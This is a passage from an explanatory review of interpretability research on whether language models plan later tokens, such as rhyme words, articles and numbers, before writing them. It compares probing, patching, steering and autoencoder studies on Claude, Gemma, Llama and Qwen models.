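The third premise can fail even when the first is secure. Hanna and Ameisen give two examples. In one, a model always outputs the same token, so a probe can predict its output any number of steps ahead. In the other, a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When this model has just written 4, its activations must encode 4, so a probe can learn to add 6 and correctly predict that the model will write 10 three steps later. But the model only has to add 2 to the last number at each step. It doesn't need to represent 10 until it is about to write it, and an earlier representation of 10 would not affect how it gets there.

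Hanna and Ameisen also tested the third premise on the story animals. They repeated Dong and colleagues' experiment and got similar probe results for Llama-3-8B, with scores between 0.6 and 0.7 out of 1 at nearly all layers. They then paired prompts that led to different animals and replaced all the activations at the last token of one prompt with those from the other. If those activations determined the choice, the story should have switched to the other prompt's animal. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested, and usually the animal did not change at all. The model may store the choice at several positions, so that replacing the activations at one of them is not enough, or it may not choose until it reaches the noun. Hanna and Ameisen favour the second explanation because the words before the animal were usually generic, such as "A small, curious", which could precede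 a fox or many other animals.

The transplants by Pal's and Pochinkov's groups change a model's output, so they are more than passive readings. But they put an activation into a run that has almost no other information. They show that the activation is enough to produce related text there, not whether the original run, which has all the preceding text available, relies on it. The fourth premise is stronger still, and Hanna and Ameisen make it a separate condition for planning.

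### Preparation and by-products

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compares two explanations for why a model would hold information about later text. In pre-caching, the model computes something now that is useful only for later tokens. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes what it needs for the next token, and the same results happen to help with later ones.

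Their way of separating the two depends on how training works. At each position, training measures the loss, a penalty that is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss. Later positions use earlier activations through attention, so a poor prediction at the end of a line can also lead to changes in how the model processes the start of it. If θᵢ stands for the weights as used at position i and Lⱼ for the loss at position j, the adjustment depends on

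sum over i of [sum over j ≥ i of ∂Lⱼ/∂θᵢ].

The terms with j greater than i reward computation at one position for helping at a later one. Wu and colleagues trained some models without these terms, a method they call myopic training. For a text of three positions, ordinary training uses six terms, and myopic training uses only the three in which i equals j. A myopic model can still read its earlier activations, but training never rewards it for making them useful later. The difference in loss between ordinary and myopic models, called the myopia gap, therefore measures how much pre-caching helps.

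They first built a task that calls for pre-caching. A small two-layer network receives a stream of random numbers. At most positions it only has to return the current number, but at randomly chosen ones it has to return the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Calculating ten sines at once is hard for such a small network, so it helps to calculate each one when its number arrives. When sums were due at 30% of positions, the ordinary model had an error of 0.003 and the myopic model had an error of 1.03. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.26. The ordinary model did far better even when sums were due at only 1% of positions, although about 90% of the sines were then never needed.

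A linear probe found sin(10x) in the ordinary model's activations at the position where the model received x. The second premise is safe here. Because x and sin(10x) have almost no linear relationship, the probe could not have calculated the sine from x, so the network must have computed it in advance.

Ordinary text gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, in both ways. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version that could not use earlier positions at all. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of having earlier text without any reward for preparing for later tokens, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. The researchers then further trained Pythia models with between 14 million and 2.8 billion weights in both ways, and the gap in loss between the two kinds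 of training grew with size from the 70-million-weight model upwards. Even the largest of these models is small by current standards, so the GPT-2 result is a poor guide to what today's models do.

Pre-caching also differs from planning, and each can occur without the other. The network that stores sines prepares for later positions, but it does not represent an outcome and choose steps towards it. A representation of "rabbit" at the line break could help a model choose "His" as the next word, if some openings lead to "rabbit" more naturally than others. That computation would be useful immediately, so myopic training could produce it. A small myopia gap is therefore weak evidence against planning.

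### Rhyme information at the line break

Ma and Rui have since compared decoding and use in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They call a position planning-compatible if a probe can read the coming rhyme there much better than at other positions. They call the position a causally active planning site only if replacing its activation redirects the rhyme.

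For the probes, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines and let each model write its own. As a control, they trained similar probes on ordinary text. The control probes' accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead it was no better than guessing from how common each token is. The rhyme word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, yet probes at the line break predicted it far more accurately than the control probes predicted tokens at that distance. They also did better than probes at the first word of the second line, which is closer to the rhyme. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 0.11 in the model with 1 billion weights to 0.38 in the one with 27 billion. In the other two families, it was clear in the largest models but could not be distinguished from zero in models with 8 billion weights or fewer.

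Under the Decodability Hypothesis, the largest models in all three families would count as planning their rhymes. Ma and Rui then patched activations between five pairs of opening lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They generated 20 completions for each pair. The table gives the share of completions that switched to the other line's rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the activations at one position in every layer.

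| Model | Last word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

The high figures for the last word are unsurprising, because replacing its activations is close to replacing the word that sets the rhyme. The line break is more informative because it carries no rhyme. Patching it had a clear effect only in Gemma-3-27B, and in the other 13 models the rate was 7% or lower.

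The third premise therefore fails in real language models as well as in invented ones. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hold information about the rhyme at the line break, but they take the rhyme from the last word of the first line. Ma and Rui suggest that the probes could succeed anyway because, if the line break attends strongly to the previous word, its activation will pick up the sound of that word, whether or not any later computation uses it.

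When Gemma-3-27B was patched one layer at a time, replacing the activation at the last word redirected the rhyme in the early layers, while replacing the one at the line break did nothing. Around layer 30 of 62, the effect at the last word dropped sharply, and the effect at the line break rose to a peak of 0.63 at layer 33, with a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.78. Ma and Rui call this a handoff. Before layer 30, information about the rhyme has not yet reached the line break, so a patch there changes nothing. Afterwards, the information has already moved, so a patch at the last word has much less effect. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, by contrast, the last word kept its influence at every layer and the line break never gained any.

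They traced the handoff to attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each draw on earlier positions in a different way. In three heads, the line break attended almost entirely to the last word, with weights of 0.95 to 0.99 out of 1. Patching any single head, or the top three together, had no measurable effect. Patching the top five, all in layers 28 and 30, redirected the rhyme in 46% of completions.

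Ma and Rui used a stricter test to isolate the route from the last word through these five heads to the line break. They ran the "fright" line with only the last word's activation replaced by the one for "fear", and saved each head's output at the line break. They then inserted the five saved outputs into a normal run on the "fright" line. The rhyme switched in 57% of completions, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation at the best layer. Inserting outputs from randomly chosen heads or from the MLPs had no effect.

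The exact rates are uncertain because there were only five pairs of lines, and at layer 33 the rates ranged from 0.40 to 0.90 between pairs. The difference between the models is more certain. When Ma and Rui used steering on a larger set of prompts, they found the same handoff in Gemma-3-27B and no effect at the line break in the other two models. Replacing the last word's activation with zeros, or with one from an unrelated sentence, almost never produced the other line's rhyme, so disruption alone does not explain the patching results. Size does not explain the difference between models either, since Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui leave the cause open. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier reported a planning site at the line break in another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

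Even in Gemma-3-27B, the experiment does not show that the model plans a particular word. Ma and Rui counted any ending that rhymed with the other line, so "appear" and "near" would both count as a switch to "fear". The five heads may carry only the sound of "fear" to the line break, and the model may then find a word with that sound when it reaches the end of the line. To show that the model planned "appear", researchers would have to find a representation of that word at the line break and show that changing it changes the ending.

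## Settling on a rhyme word before the line is written

Lindsey and colleagues found a representation of the word itself in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an attribution graph for "rabbit", the last word of the carrot couplet. As the planning account predicts, an important part of the computation ran through the line break before the second line. Features on the last token of "grab it" activated features for its rhyming sound, which activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The features for these endings were active at the line break and strengthened other features, at the end of the second line, that make the model write "rabbit".

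Hanna and Ameisen observe that the "rabbit" features seem to represent the word wherever it comes up, not just when the model is planning. Whether they are part of a plan therefore depends on when they are active and what they do. They are active before the model has written any of the line, so the researchers had to find out whether they affect how the line turns out.

Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph on Claude itself. They suppressed the features for the planned words and the rhyming sound at the line break, and injected features for other words and sounds. These changes strongly affected the probability of the last word.

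They then intervened at one token of the couplet at a time, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit", adding a "green" feature from a different poem, and measuring how likely the model was to end the line differently. The intervention worked only at the line break. Suppression could not have done much at the other tokens, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features were not active there. But "green" was new wherever they added it, and adding it in the middle of the line had no effect either. This suggests that the model chooses its ending using what is represented at the line break, not just any word represented nearby.

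The planned word also affected the words before it. Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph, for the word "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The same "rabbit" features at the line break promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model replaced "like" with a transition that suited "habit", the other candidate. Having two candidates is a step towards search, but the experiment does not show that the model compared the lines they would need.

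Finally, the researchers injected the "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems and let the model rewrite the whole line. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it originally wrote a line ending in "peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" injected, it wrote about "the path of a lone white rabbit". In another poem, the "rabbit" feature produced "Soft and slow like a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent the animal as well as the word.

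### What the numbers measure

The 70% figure measures how often a word that the researchers put into the model controls the ending, not how often Claude plans its poems. The new lines mostly lead up to the new word sensibly, although one poem about a bot named Claude ended awkwardly with "who tried to be helpful and green". But "green" does not rhyme with "light", so the injected feature was strong enough to override the rhyme. A feature that the model activates by itself may have less influence. Suppressing a feature gives better evidence about the unaltered model, because it removes something the model was already using.

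It is less certain how often the model plans on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in about half of the poems they studied, and they offer two explanations for the rest. Their cross-layer transcoder may have no feature for the planned word, in which case Claude 3.5 Haiku might plan nearly every rhyme. Or the model may not always plan, in which case it might improvise half of its rhymes. Studying more poems with the same transcoder would not show which explanation is right, but a method that does not need a transcoder might.

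Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, separates the argument for planning into three claims:

1. The intervention works at a single position and has no effect at the others.
2. That position is the line break, several words before the rhyme.
3. Features that represent the planned word are active at the line break before the model writes the line.

The first claim is compatible with improvisation. If a model chose its rhyme at the last moment, an intervention just before the last word would change the ending, but earlier interventions would not. The case for planning therefore depends on the second and third claims. Lindsey and colleagues have evidence for all three, but they varied the position of the intervention in only one poem and did not publish the steering strength.

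### The carrot couplet in later Claude models

Anthropic has since repeated part of the experiment on a newer model with a different tool. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model as a pair. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it in English. The other reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to contain much of the information in the original activation.

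The researchers gave the carrot line to Claude Opus 4.6 and read the description of its activation at the line break. The description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit as the likely ending. These descriptions are unreliable in their details, and this one mentioned a "Foolish poetry!" header that was not in the prompt. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes, and they treated the idea that the model planned to end on a rabbit as a hypothesis to test.

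To test it, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations and subtracted the original from the edited one to get a direction d. At the line break only, they then replaced the activation h with

h + α × |h| × d / |d|,

where |h| and |d| are the lengths of the two vectors and α sets the strength. When α was 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the commonest endings, about equally often, in lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". "House" was never the target ending. It had taken the place of "habit", the second candidate, so its appearance suggests that the edit replaced both candidates.

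The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may have its main effect at a different layer from the one they steered, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the rebuilt activation may be imprecise. They also tried replacing the whole activation at the line break with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect in Opus 4.6, but in Claude 3.5 Haiku it consistently produced "mouse" when done at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

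The Haiku result is the more useful one for judging the original study. It confirms without using the transcoder that the line break controls the ending, so the finding does not depend on the features Lindsey and colleagues happened to have. However, it concerns the same couplet and comes from the same company, and it does not cover the half of the poems in which they found no planned word.

Anthropic published another example in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each single-token word in the vocabulary, the lens finds a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later, on average over many texts. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night," and the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second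 line. The model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight."

When the researchers swapped the direction for "fight" with the one for "light", the model wrote "morning" where it had written "coming", and the line ended in "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" is evidence that the model had settled on a particular ending before it reached the last word. But the researchers made the swap at every token, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model settled on "fight" at the line break or only a word or two before writing it.

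### A replication in small models and its correction

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot examine Claude's activations, so they have looked for the same mechanism in models whose weights are public. An early attempt, Jacopin's *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), used Gemma 2 2B, which has 2.6 billion weights, and Llama 3.2 1B. Jacopin is the sole author of both this paper and the later stress test, so the stress test is a revision of this work, not an independent check.

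In the earlier paper, Jacopin gave the models three complete lines of verse and a fourth that lacked only its rhyme word. In one poem, the third line ends with "about" and the fourth begins "And found a hidden passage". At each token in turn, Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about" and injected a feature for "around". In Gemma, the probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 for interventions at every token except the last, where it rose to 0.457.

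The first version of the paper called this last position the planning site and presented the result as a replication of the Claude finding. In July 2026, Jacopin added a note withdrawing part of this. The graph had the same shape as Anthropic's, with one tall spike, but the spike was immediately before the rhyme word, not at the line break. In further experiments, the same intervention at the line break had no effect on the rhyme. The revised paper therefore makes only the first of the three claims above and calls the position a "commitment site".

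Jacopin also corrected an analysis that had found rhyme features active at the last position. The software had read the activations from the wrong point in the network. At the correct point, three features had activations of zero instead of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36. The steering results did not depend on this analysis.

The paper's larger thesis is that transformers show "prolepsis", from the Greek for taking something beforehand: a model commits to an answer in an early layer, particular attention heads carry the commitment forward, and no later layer corrects it. Jacopin's evidence that the commitment is final is that injecting a contradictory feature in layers 23 to 25 of Gemma's 26 layers, at up to twice the original strength, did not switch the output. Jacopin also proposed that a network needs more than 16 layers to commit to a rhyme, because Gemma rhymed more reliably than the 16-layer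 Llama. The revised version presents this as a hypothesis, and a comparison of two models with different training can't support a stronger claim.

Even if the account is right, it concerns how early in its layers the model selects a word, whereas planning a rhyme requires selecting the word early in the text. A model that selects "rabbit" in an early layer while processing "starving" has still not selected it until the line is nearly finished. Jacopin found the same pattern when Llama recalled facts. By layer 12, changing the activations at the words that name the subject no longer changed the answer. Recalling a fact does not involve preparing for a later word, so the pattern is not a sign of planning.

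### Why the last position has the most influence

The September paper tests the three claims more widely. Jacopin paired four open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights with publicly available cross-layer transcoders to make seven test cases. In each case, the intervention worked at only one position, which was the last token in six cases and the token before it in the seventh. Jacopin also reanalysed 444 combinations of a poem and an injected word. In 247 of them, the best position had more than ten times the effect of a typical one, and it was always the last token.

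This agreement could arise because the sweep finds the position where any intervention has the most effect, regardless of where the model chooses the rhyme word. The next word depends directly on the activation at the last position, so a feature that promotes "around" has a short path to the output when a researcher injects it there. A feature injected earlier has to pass through attention first.

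A reviewer raised this objection, and Jacopin tested it by injecting features chosen at random. Each random feature promotes a particular word, so Jacopin measured the probability of that word at each position. All ten random features had their greatest effect at the last position in Gemma, as did nine out of ten in Llama and six out of ten in the smallest Qwen model. The others had no clear peak. The method would therefore have found much the same location using features unrelated to rhyme.

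The rhyme features raised the probability of their words to 0.48 in Gemma and 0.85 in Llama, while the best random features reached only 0.0000036 and 0.0029. In the Qwen model, the rhyme feature raised the probability to only 0.009, about four times what the best random feature achieved. In the other four test cases, the probability stayed below 0.00001, too low to change what the model writes. Jacopin also ran the test on copies of Gemma with random or shuffled weights and found no comparable spike, so the effect depends on what the network has learned.

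The control weakens the first claim as evidence of planning, but it makes the Claude result harder to dismiss. If Lindsey and colleagues had only found the position where an injected word most easily changes the ending, the effect in their sweep should have peaked near the end of the line. It peaked at the line break, where an injected word has to influence the ending across several intervening words.

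### Steering while the model writes the whole line

Jacopin's first prompts stopped just before the rhyme, so the models had almost nothing left to plan. In a second experiment, the prompt ended at the line break after the third line, and the model had to write the whole fourth line. This setup is closer to the Claude experiment. It also favours the planning hypothesis, because the line break is now the last token of the prompt, where an intervention has the most effect. The table compares lines written with and without steering. Gemma appears twice because Jacopin used two transcoders, the larger of which has features for individual words.

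| Model and transcoder | Lines per condition | Injected word came first: unsteered, steered | Line ended in the injected rhyme: unsteered, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 426,000 features | 720 | 0, 703 | 21, 38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 2.5 million features | 720 | 0, 366 | 0, 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 540 | 1, 470 | 0, 4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 180 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |

In Gemma and Llama, the injected word usually appeared straight away and the rhyme hardly changed. A typical steered line, "Around the beach he soon found out," opens with the injected word and still ends on the rhyme that the poem called for. Much of the rise from 21 to 38 in the first row came from lines that ended on "around" after already opening with it, so the rise is weak evidence of planning. Without the lines that ended on "around", the counts were 17 and 23, a difference that chance could easily produce.

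Injecting "green" at the line break made Claude 3.5 Haiku write a line that led up to that word and ended with it. In the small models, the same kind of intervention had a strong but brief effect. Jacopin's test could have detected a changed rhyme in as few as 1.3% to 6.1% of lines, depending on the model, so an effect near Claude's 70% would have been obvious.

The injected features may explain some of the contrast. Lindsey and colleagues started from a finished word and traced back to the features that led to it. Jacopin had no tool for making attribution graphs with these transcoders, so searched for features whose output points towards a rhyming word. This method tends to find features that make the model say a word immediately. Such features resemble the ones at the end of the line in Claude, which are distinct from the "rabbit" features at the line break. Jacopin's features were also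 inactive at the position where steering worked, so "suppressing" them only added a push in the opposite direction, and none of the seven cases reproduced the removal of an active plan.

Jacopin tried to close this gap by examining every active feature at the line breaks of one poem per case and counting those whose output pointed to the coming rhyme. These features were no more concentrated at line breaks than in the middle of a line. In Gemma, they made up 0.00% of active features at line breaks and 0.28% at the comparison tokens. In Llama, they made up 1.02% and 2.06%. But he still classified features by the words they promote, so a plan in some other form would not show up.

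### Replacing the whole line break

Activation patching avoids the problem because it needs no features. Jacopin wrote pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. He replaced Gemma's activations at the line break of one poem, in every layer, with those from the other, and Gemma then wrote the fourth line. If the line break held a plan for the rhyme in any form, the replacement should have transferred it.

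With patching, the line switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without. A difference this small could be due to chance, though the test was sensitive enough to detect switching in 1.4% of lines. The line kept its own poem's rhyme in 384 cases with patching and 357 without. The patched activations differed from the originals, so the line break contained some information about the preceding word. As in most of the models that Ma and Rui tested, that information did not determine the rhyme.

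This is the paper's strongest evidence against a plan at the line break, but it comes from only one model, which rhymes poorly. Gemma produced the expected rhyme in only 357 of the 1,260 unpatched lines (28%). Jacopin could not run the test on Llama, which rhymed in at most 8% of such poems. A model that often fails to rhyme has less to plan, so its failure to use the line break reveals little about models that rhyme well.

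Jacopin considers three explanations. The small models may lack a mechanism that larger ones have; Jacopin estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is a hundred to a thousand times their size. They may plan in a form that the transcoders cannot capture, although the patching result counts against this for Gemma. Or they may improvise, choosing the rhyme when they reach it. Improvisation is the simplest explanation, and an earlier version of the paper stated it as a finding. Jacopin withdrew that claim after reviewers pointed out that failing to find a plan does not prove there is none. In the published version, Jacopin calls the result a boundary condition, which limits where the Claude finding applies without refuting it.

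Model size alone does not seem to determine whether the line break controls the rhyme, since Ma and Rui found differences between larger models. Gemma-3-27B is a good place to look for a planned word because it is the one model in which they found this control. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have already trained one of their autoencoders on that model, so researchers could use it to read the activation at the line break, change the word it describes, and see whether the line's ending changes too.

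## Working back from a chosen word to the words before it

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "rabbit" features at the line break affected the words leading up to "rabbit" as well as "rabbit" itself. Hanna and Ameisen built a definition of latent planning on that result. A model that has read n tokens is planning for a word or concept t only if it has a representation of t that meets two conditions:

1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1.
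2. Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to produce a context that licenses t.

A context licenses a word if the word fits there. For example, "an" licenses "accountant", but "a" does not. Because k is greater than 1, at least one token must come before t, so predicting the next word does not count.

In the paper's example of a case that meets only the first condition, a model reads "The capital of Texas" and continues with "is Austin". The model may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from naming the city. But "is" would come next whatever the capital was, so the model can write it without knowing the answer. Unless the representation of "Austin" helps to produce "is", the model has recalled the answer early without preparing for it. An earlier version of the paper, *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*,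 calls this definition "stringent".

### Articles and verbs that depend on a later word

Hanna and Ameisen tested the definition on sentences in which a small word must agree with a word that comes after it. In one task, the model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" and must choose between "a" and "an" before it names the profession. In another, it reads that there were 5 dogs and 4 of them went away, and must write "is" rather than "are" before the number 1. A Spanish task describes something, such as an eight-tentacled sea animal, and requires "el" or "la" before the noun. The three tasks had 458, 360 and 411 examples, and the researchers ran them on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights.

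They measured recall, which is how often a model wrote a particular word when the example required it. Every model had a recall above 80% for "a", as expected, since "a" is the more common article. The two smallest models never wrote "an". Recall of "an" was higher in the model with 4 billion weights and higher still in the one with 8 billion, but it passed 80% only in the largest model. For "is", the two smallest models failed, the 4-billion model scored just below chance, and the two largest were always right. Recall of "la" also improved with size but never passed 60%.

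The small models could subtract but did not use the answer to choose the verb. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, these models still gave the right number almost every time, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". The 14-billion-parameter model, by contrast, tended to write "1" when the researchers supplied "is" where "are" belonged, even though the subtraction gave another number.

Attribution graphs showed how the larger models might choose the correct article. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the article, and they strengthened other features that promote "an". To test this, the researchers counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the last token of the prompt and either promoted the coming word or had that word in five of the ten passages that activated it most.

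Setting these features to zero made the models less likely to write "an" where they had correctly written it before. Multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely where the models had wrongly written "a", and this also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Multiplying random features did not help. Neither zeroing nor multiplying the original features had much effect when the right article was "a", presumably because a model can write the more common article by default.

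The two middle-sized models therefore seem to have a mechanism that is not reliably active. Far fewer planning features were active when they got "an" wrong than when they got it right. The Spanish task gave little evidence either way, because the researchers found few planning features for it and changing them made almost no difference.

### Ruling out a direct link and a stored phrase

The "accountant" feature could directly raise the probability of "an" if it happened to point partly in the direction that makes the model write "an". If something else in the network promoted both "a" and "an", that small increase would be enough to make the model write "an" instead of "a".

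Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while holding all other features at their original values. Any direct effect on the output would remain, but an effect that passed through "say 'an'" features would disappear. The effects became much weaker, and amplifying the planning features hurt as often as it helped. They also used these features to steer the models in the middle of unrelated children's stories. The models often produced the planned word but seldom put "a" or "an" before it, so the features do not simply promote articles.

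Another objection is that the model may store "an accountant" as one long word. Writing "an" would then be like writing the first syllable of "accountant", and nobody would call that planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also prepare for the number in "there is 1 dog left", a phrase much less likely to be stored as a single unit. This seems right about the whole phrase, but the models could still store a smaller link from the idea of one thing to the verb "is".

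Another test used Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". The researchers took ten sentences that need different measure words and replaced the planning features in one sentence with those from another. The measure word changed as expected in about 20% of cases in the least responsive model and 52% in the most responsive. Freezing the other features roughly halved the effect. A direct link from the planning features to the measure word therefore explains more of this result than of the English one, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns.

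### Rhymes without much preparation

For a longer test, Hanna and Ameisen returned to couplets. They had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model write 985 opening lines on 43 topics, and each of the five smaller models wrote a second line. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if a shared vowel sound counted as a rhyme.

The attribution graphs suggested that the larger models mostly began the second line without preparing its ending. Features that detect when a line of verse is about to end made the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it had to match. When the researchers amplified these features early in the line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens sooner than usual.

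Researchers tested for planning by taking couplets that a model had rhymed successfully and changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line. They multiplied the features for the original sound by −3 and added those from a different couplet at seven times their usual strength. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words before the rhyme also changed, and in the models with 8 and 14 billion weights they changed more than they would from random sampling alone.

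A change in the earlier words counts as backward planning only if the new words suit the new ending. Suppose steering replaced the sound of "grab it" with the sound of "light", and the model's second line changed from "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" to "He ate it all by candlelight". Researchers would remove the last word from both lines, keep steering towards "light", and have the model finish each one. If the model had written the new line to prepare for the new rhyme, it should find a rhyme for "light" more easily when finishing that line than when finishing the original.

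With steering, the models reached the new rhyme about equally often from the original line and the rewritten one. Without steering, they returned to the original rhyme almost every time from the original line and nearly 60% of the time from the rewritten one. This gap is weak evidence of preparation. The researchers had selected couplets in which the original line led to a successful rhyme, so the first figure was bound to be high. They concluded that the models plan forward in couplets but show no strong backward planning.

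There were signs of preparation over a few words. In a small minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model had features for a particular rhyme word, such as "night", that were active shortly before that word. Steering with such features in children's stories sometimes produced phrases such as "in the night" or "had a recurring dream", where the earlier words fit the target word. But even in this model, only about 10% of outputs contained the target word, stayed coherent and adapted the words before it.

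### A different test on 23 models

Maar and colleagues studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights and reached a more positive conclusion. They call implicit planning a universal mechanism, present even in the smallest of these models. Their definition also has a forward and a backward part, but the earlier representation only has to encode some property of the later word, such as its sound. Backward planning succeeds if the words in between make the intended ending more likely.

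The researchers measured this by removing the first line. Gemma 2 9B, for example, followed a line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They then gave the model only "And stood for years, enduring every" and had it supply the last word. All 23 models chose a word with the intended rhyme more often after lines written for that rhyme than after lines written for other rhymes, so the lines themselves made that rhyme more likely.

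Next, they steered each model towards a different rhyme at a single token near the end of the first line. After a line about "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". When the researchers again removed the first line and the last word, the steered lines led to their new rhymes about as often as unsteered lines led to their original ones.

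Maar and colleagues also used questions with one-word answers, in pairs such as "elephant" and "whale". Steering at the end of a question made the model more likely to give the other answer, and it shifted the choice between "a" and "an" in the expected direction in all 23 models. They count this as backward planning because the article comes before the noun. However, they made each steering vector from the average difference between questions with answers such as "an elephant" and "a whale". The vector may therefore also contain information about the article, and could change it directly.

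A smaller experiment on verbs supports this worry when steering in one direction but not the other. The researchers asked Gemma 3 27B questions such as how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost. Steering from "3" towards "1" produced "is" in 9.4% of cases and "1" in 9.0%, although for the question about keys the figures were 93% and 58%. Adding "is" to the prompt never made the model answer "1", so the verb alone did not cause the new answer. Steering from "1" towards "3" produced "are" in 52.8% of cases but never produced "3", so it changed the verb without changing the answer.

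They traced the rhyme effect most closely in Gemma 2 9B, one of the few models they could steer well at the line break. In the "brick" couplet, steering changed the model's preferred ending from "every trick" to "sun and rain". Two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, carried most of this effect. Copying only their outputs from the steered run into an unsteered run reproduced 89% of the change in preference. Across four couplets, the figure ranged from 59% to 93%.

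Throughout the second line, these heads attended to the last word of the first line and to the line break, but they influenced the output only at certain positions, usually near the end. They contributed little to question answering, where a head in layer 39 mattered more. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found different mechanisms for articles and couplets, so neither study provides evidence of a general planning module.

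### Why the two studies disagree about small models

Part of the disagreement comes from where the researchers intervened. In most models, Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme by intervening at the last word of the first line but not at the line break. Ma and Rui found the same pattern by patching. In Qwen3, the effect at the last word grew with model size, from 1% of completions at 0.6 billion weights to 42% at 4 billion and 63% at 14 billion.

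Changing the activation at the last word is almost the same as changing the word that sets the rhyme, so a model that improvises would also end on the new rhyme. The same doubt applies to Hanna and Ameisen's rhyme features, which they changed at the end of the first line. Both couplet studies therefore show that the models use the rhyme they are given, but are weak evidence that the models have already chosen a word to match it.

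Their disagreement over backward planning has more to do with the measurements. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while the model supplied the last word, which may have hidden small differences between the two lines. Maar and colleagues removed both the steering and the first line, so only the wording of the second line could lead to the rhyme. A line also only had to do better than chance. They steered with the whole average difference between activations, whereas Hanna and Ameisen changed only the rhyme features found by a search rule, which they say misses many.

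The regeneration test is more sensitive, but it cannot show how early the preparation began. After "bathed in a golden", "light" is a likely next word even if the model began preparing for it only two or three words before the end. Both sets of results would make sense if small models adjusted the last few words to suit a rhyme but did not compose the whole line around it. The attention heads that Maar and colleagues describe fit this explanation, since they act mostly near the end of the line.

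The results on articles are easier to reconcile. Hanna and Ameisen count a model as failing if it usually writes "a" where "an" belongs, while Maar and colleagues look for any shift towards the right article when they steer the model. A model can fail the first test and pass the second, as the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen models did when amplifying their planning features made "an" more likely. Maar and colleagues also made the task easier by keeping only questions that at least two of three small models could answer, and by putting two worked examples before each question, one with "a" and one with "an".

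Planning for a particular word has been harder to find. Maar and colleagues tried to steer two Gemma models between "night" and "light", which rhyme, so changing the rhyme sound would not be enough to switch between them. Steering at the line break changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for specific words may emerge only in larger models.

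### Later tokens in computer code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked for similar mechanisms in Gemma 2 2B as it wrote code. They required a feature to promote a token the model would write later. Subtracting the feature also had to change the next token and at least one other token on the way to the later one, and remove the later token from the output. This is less strict than Hanna and Ameisen's second condition, because the tokens on the way have to change but do not have to suit the later token.

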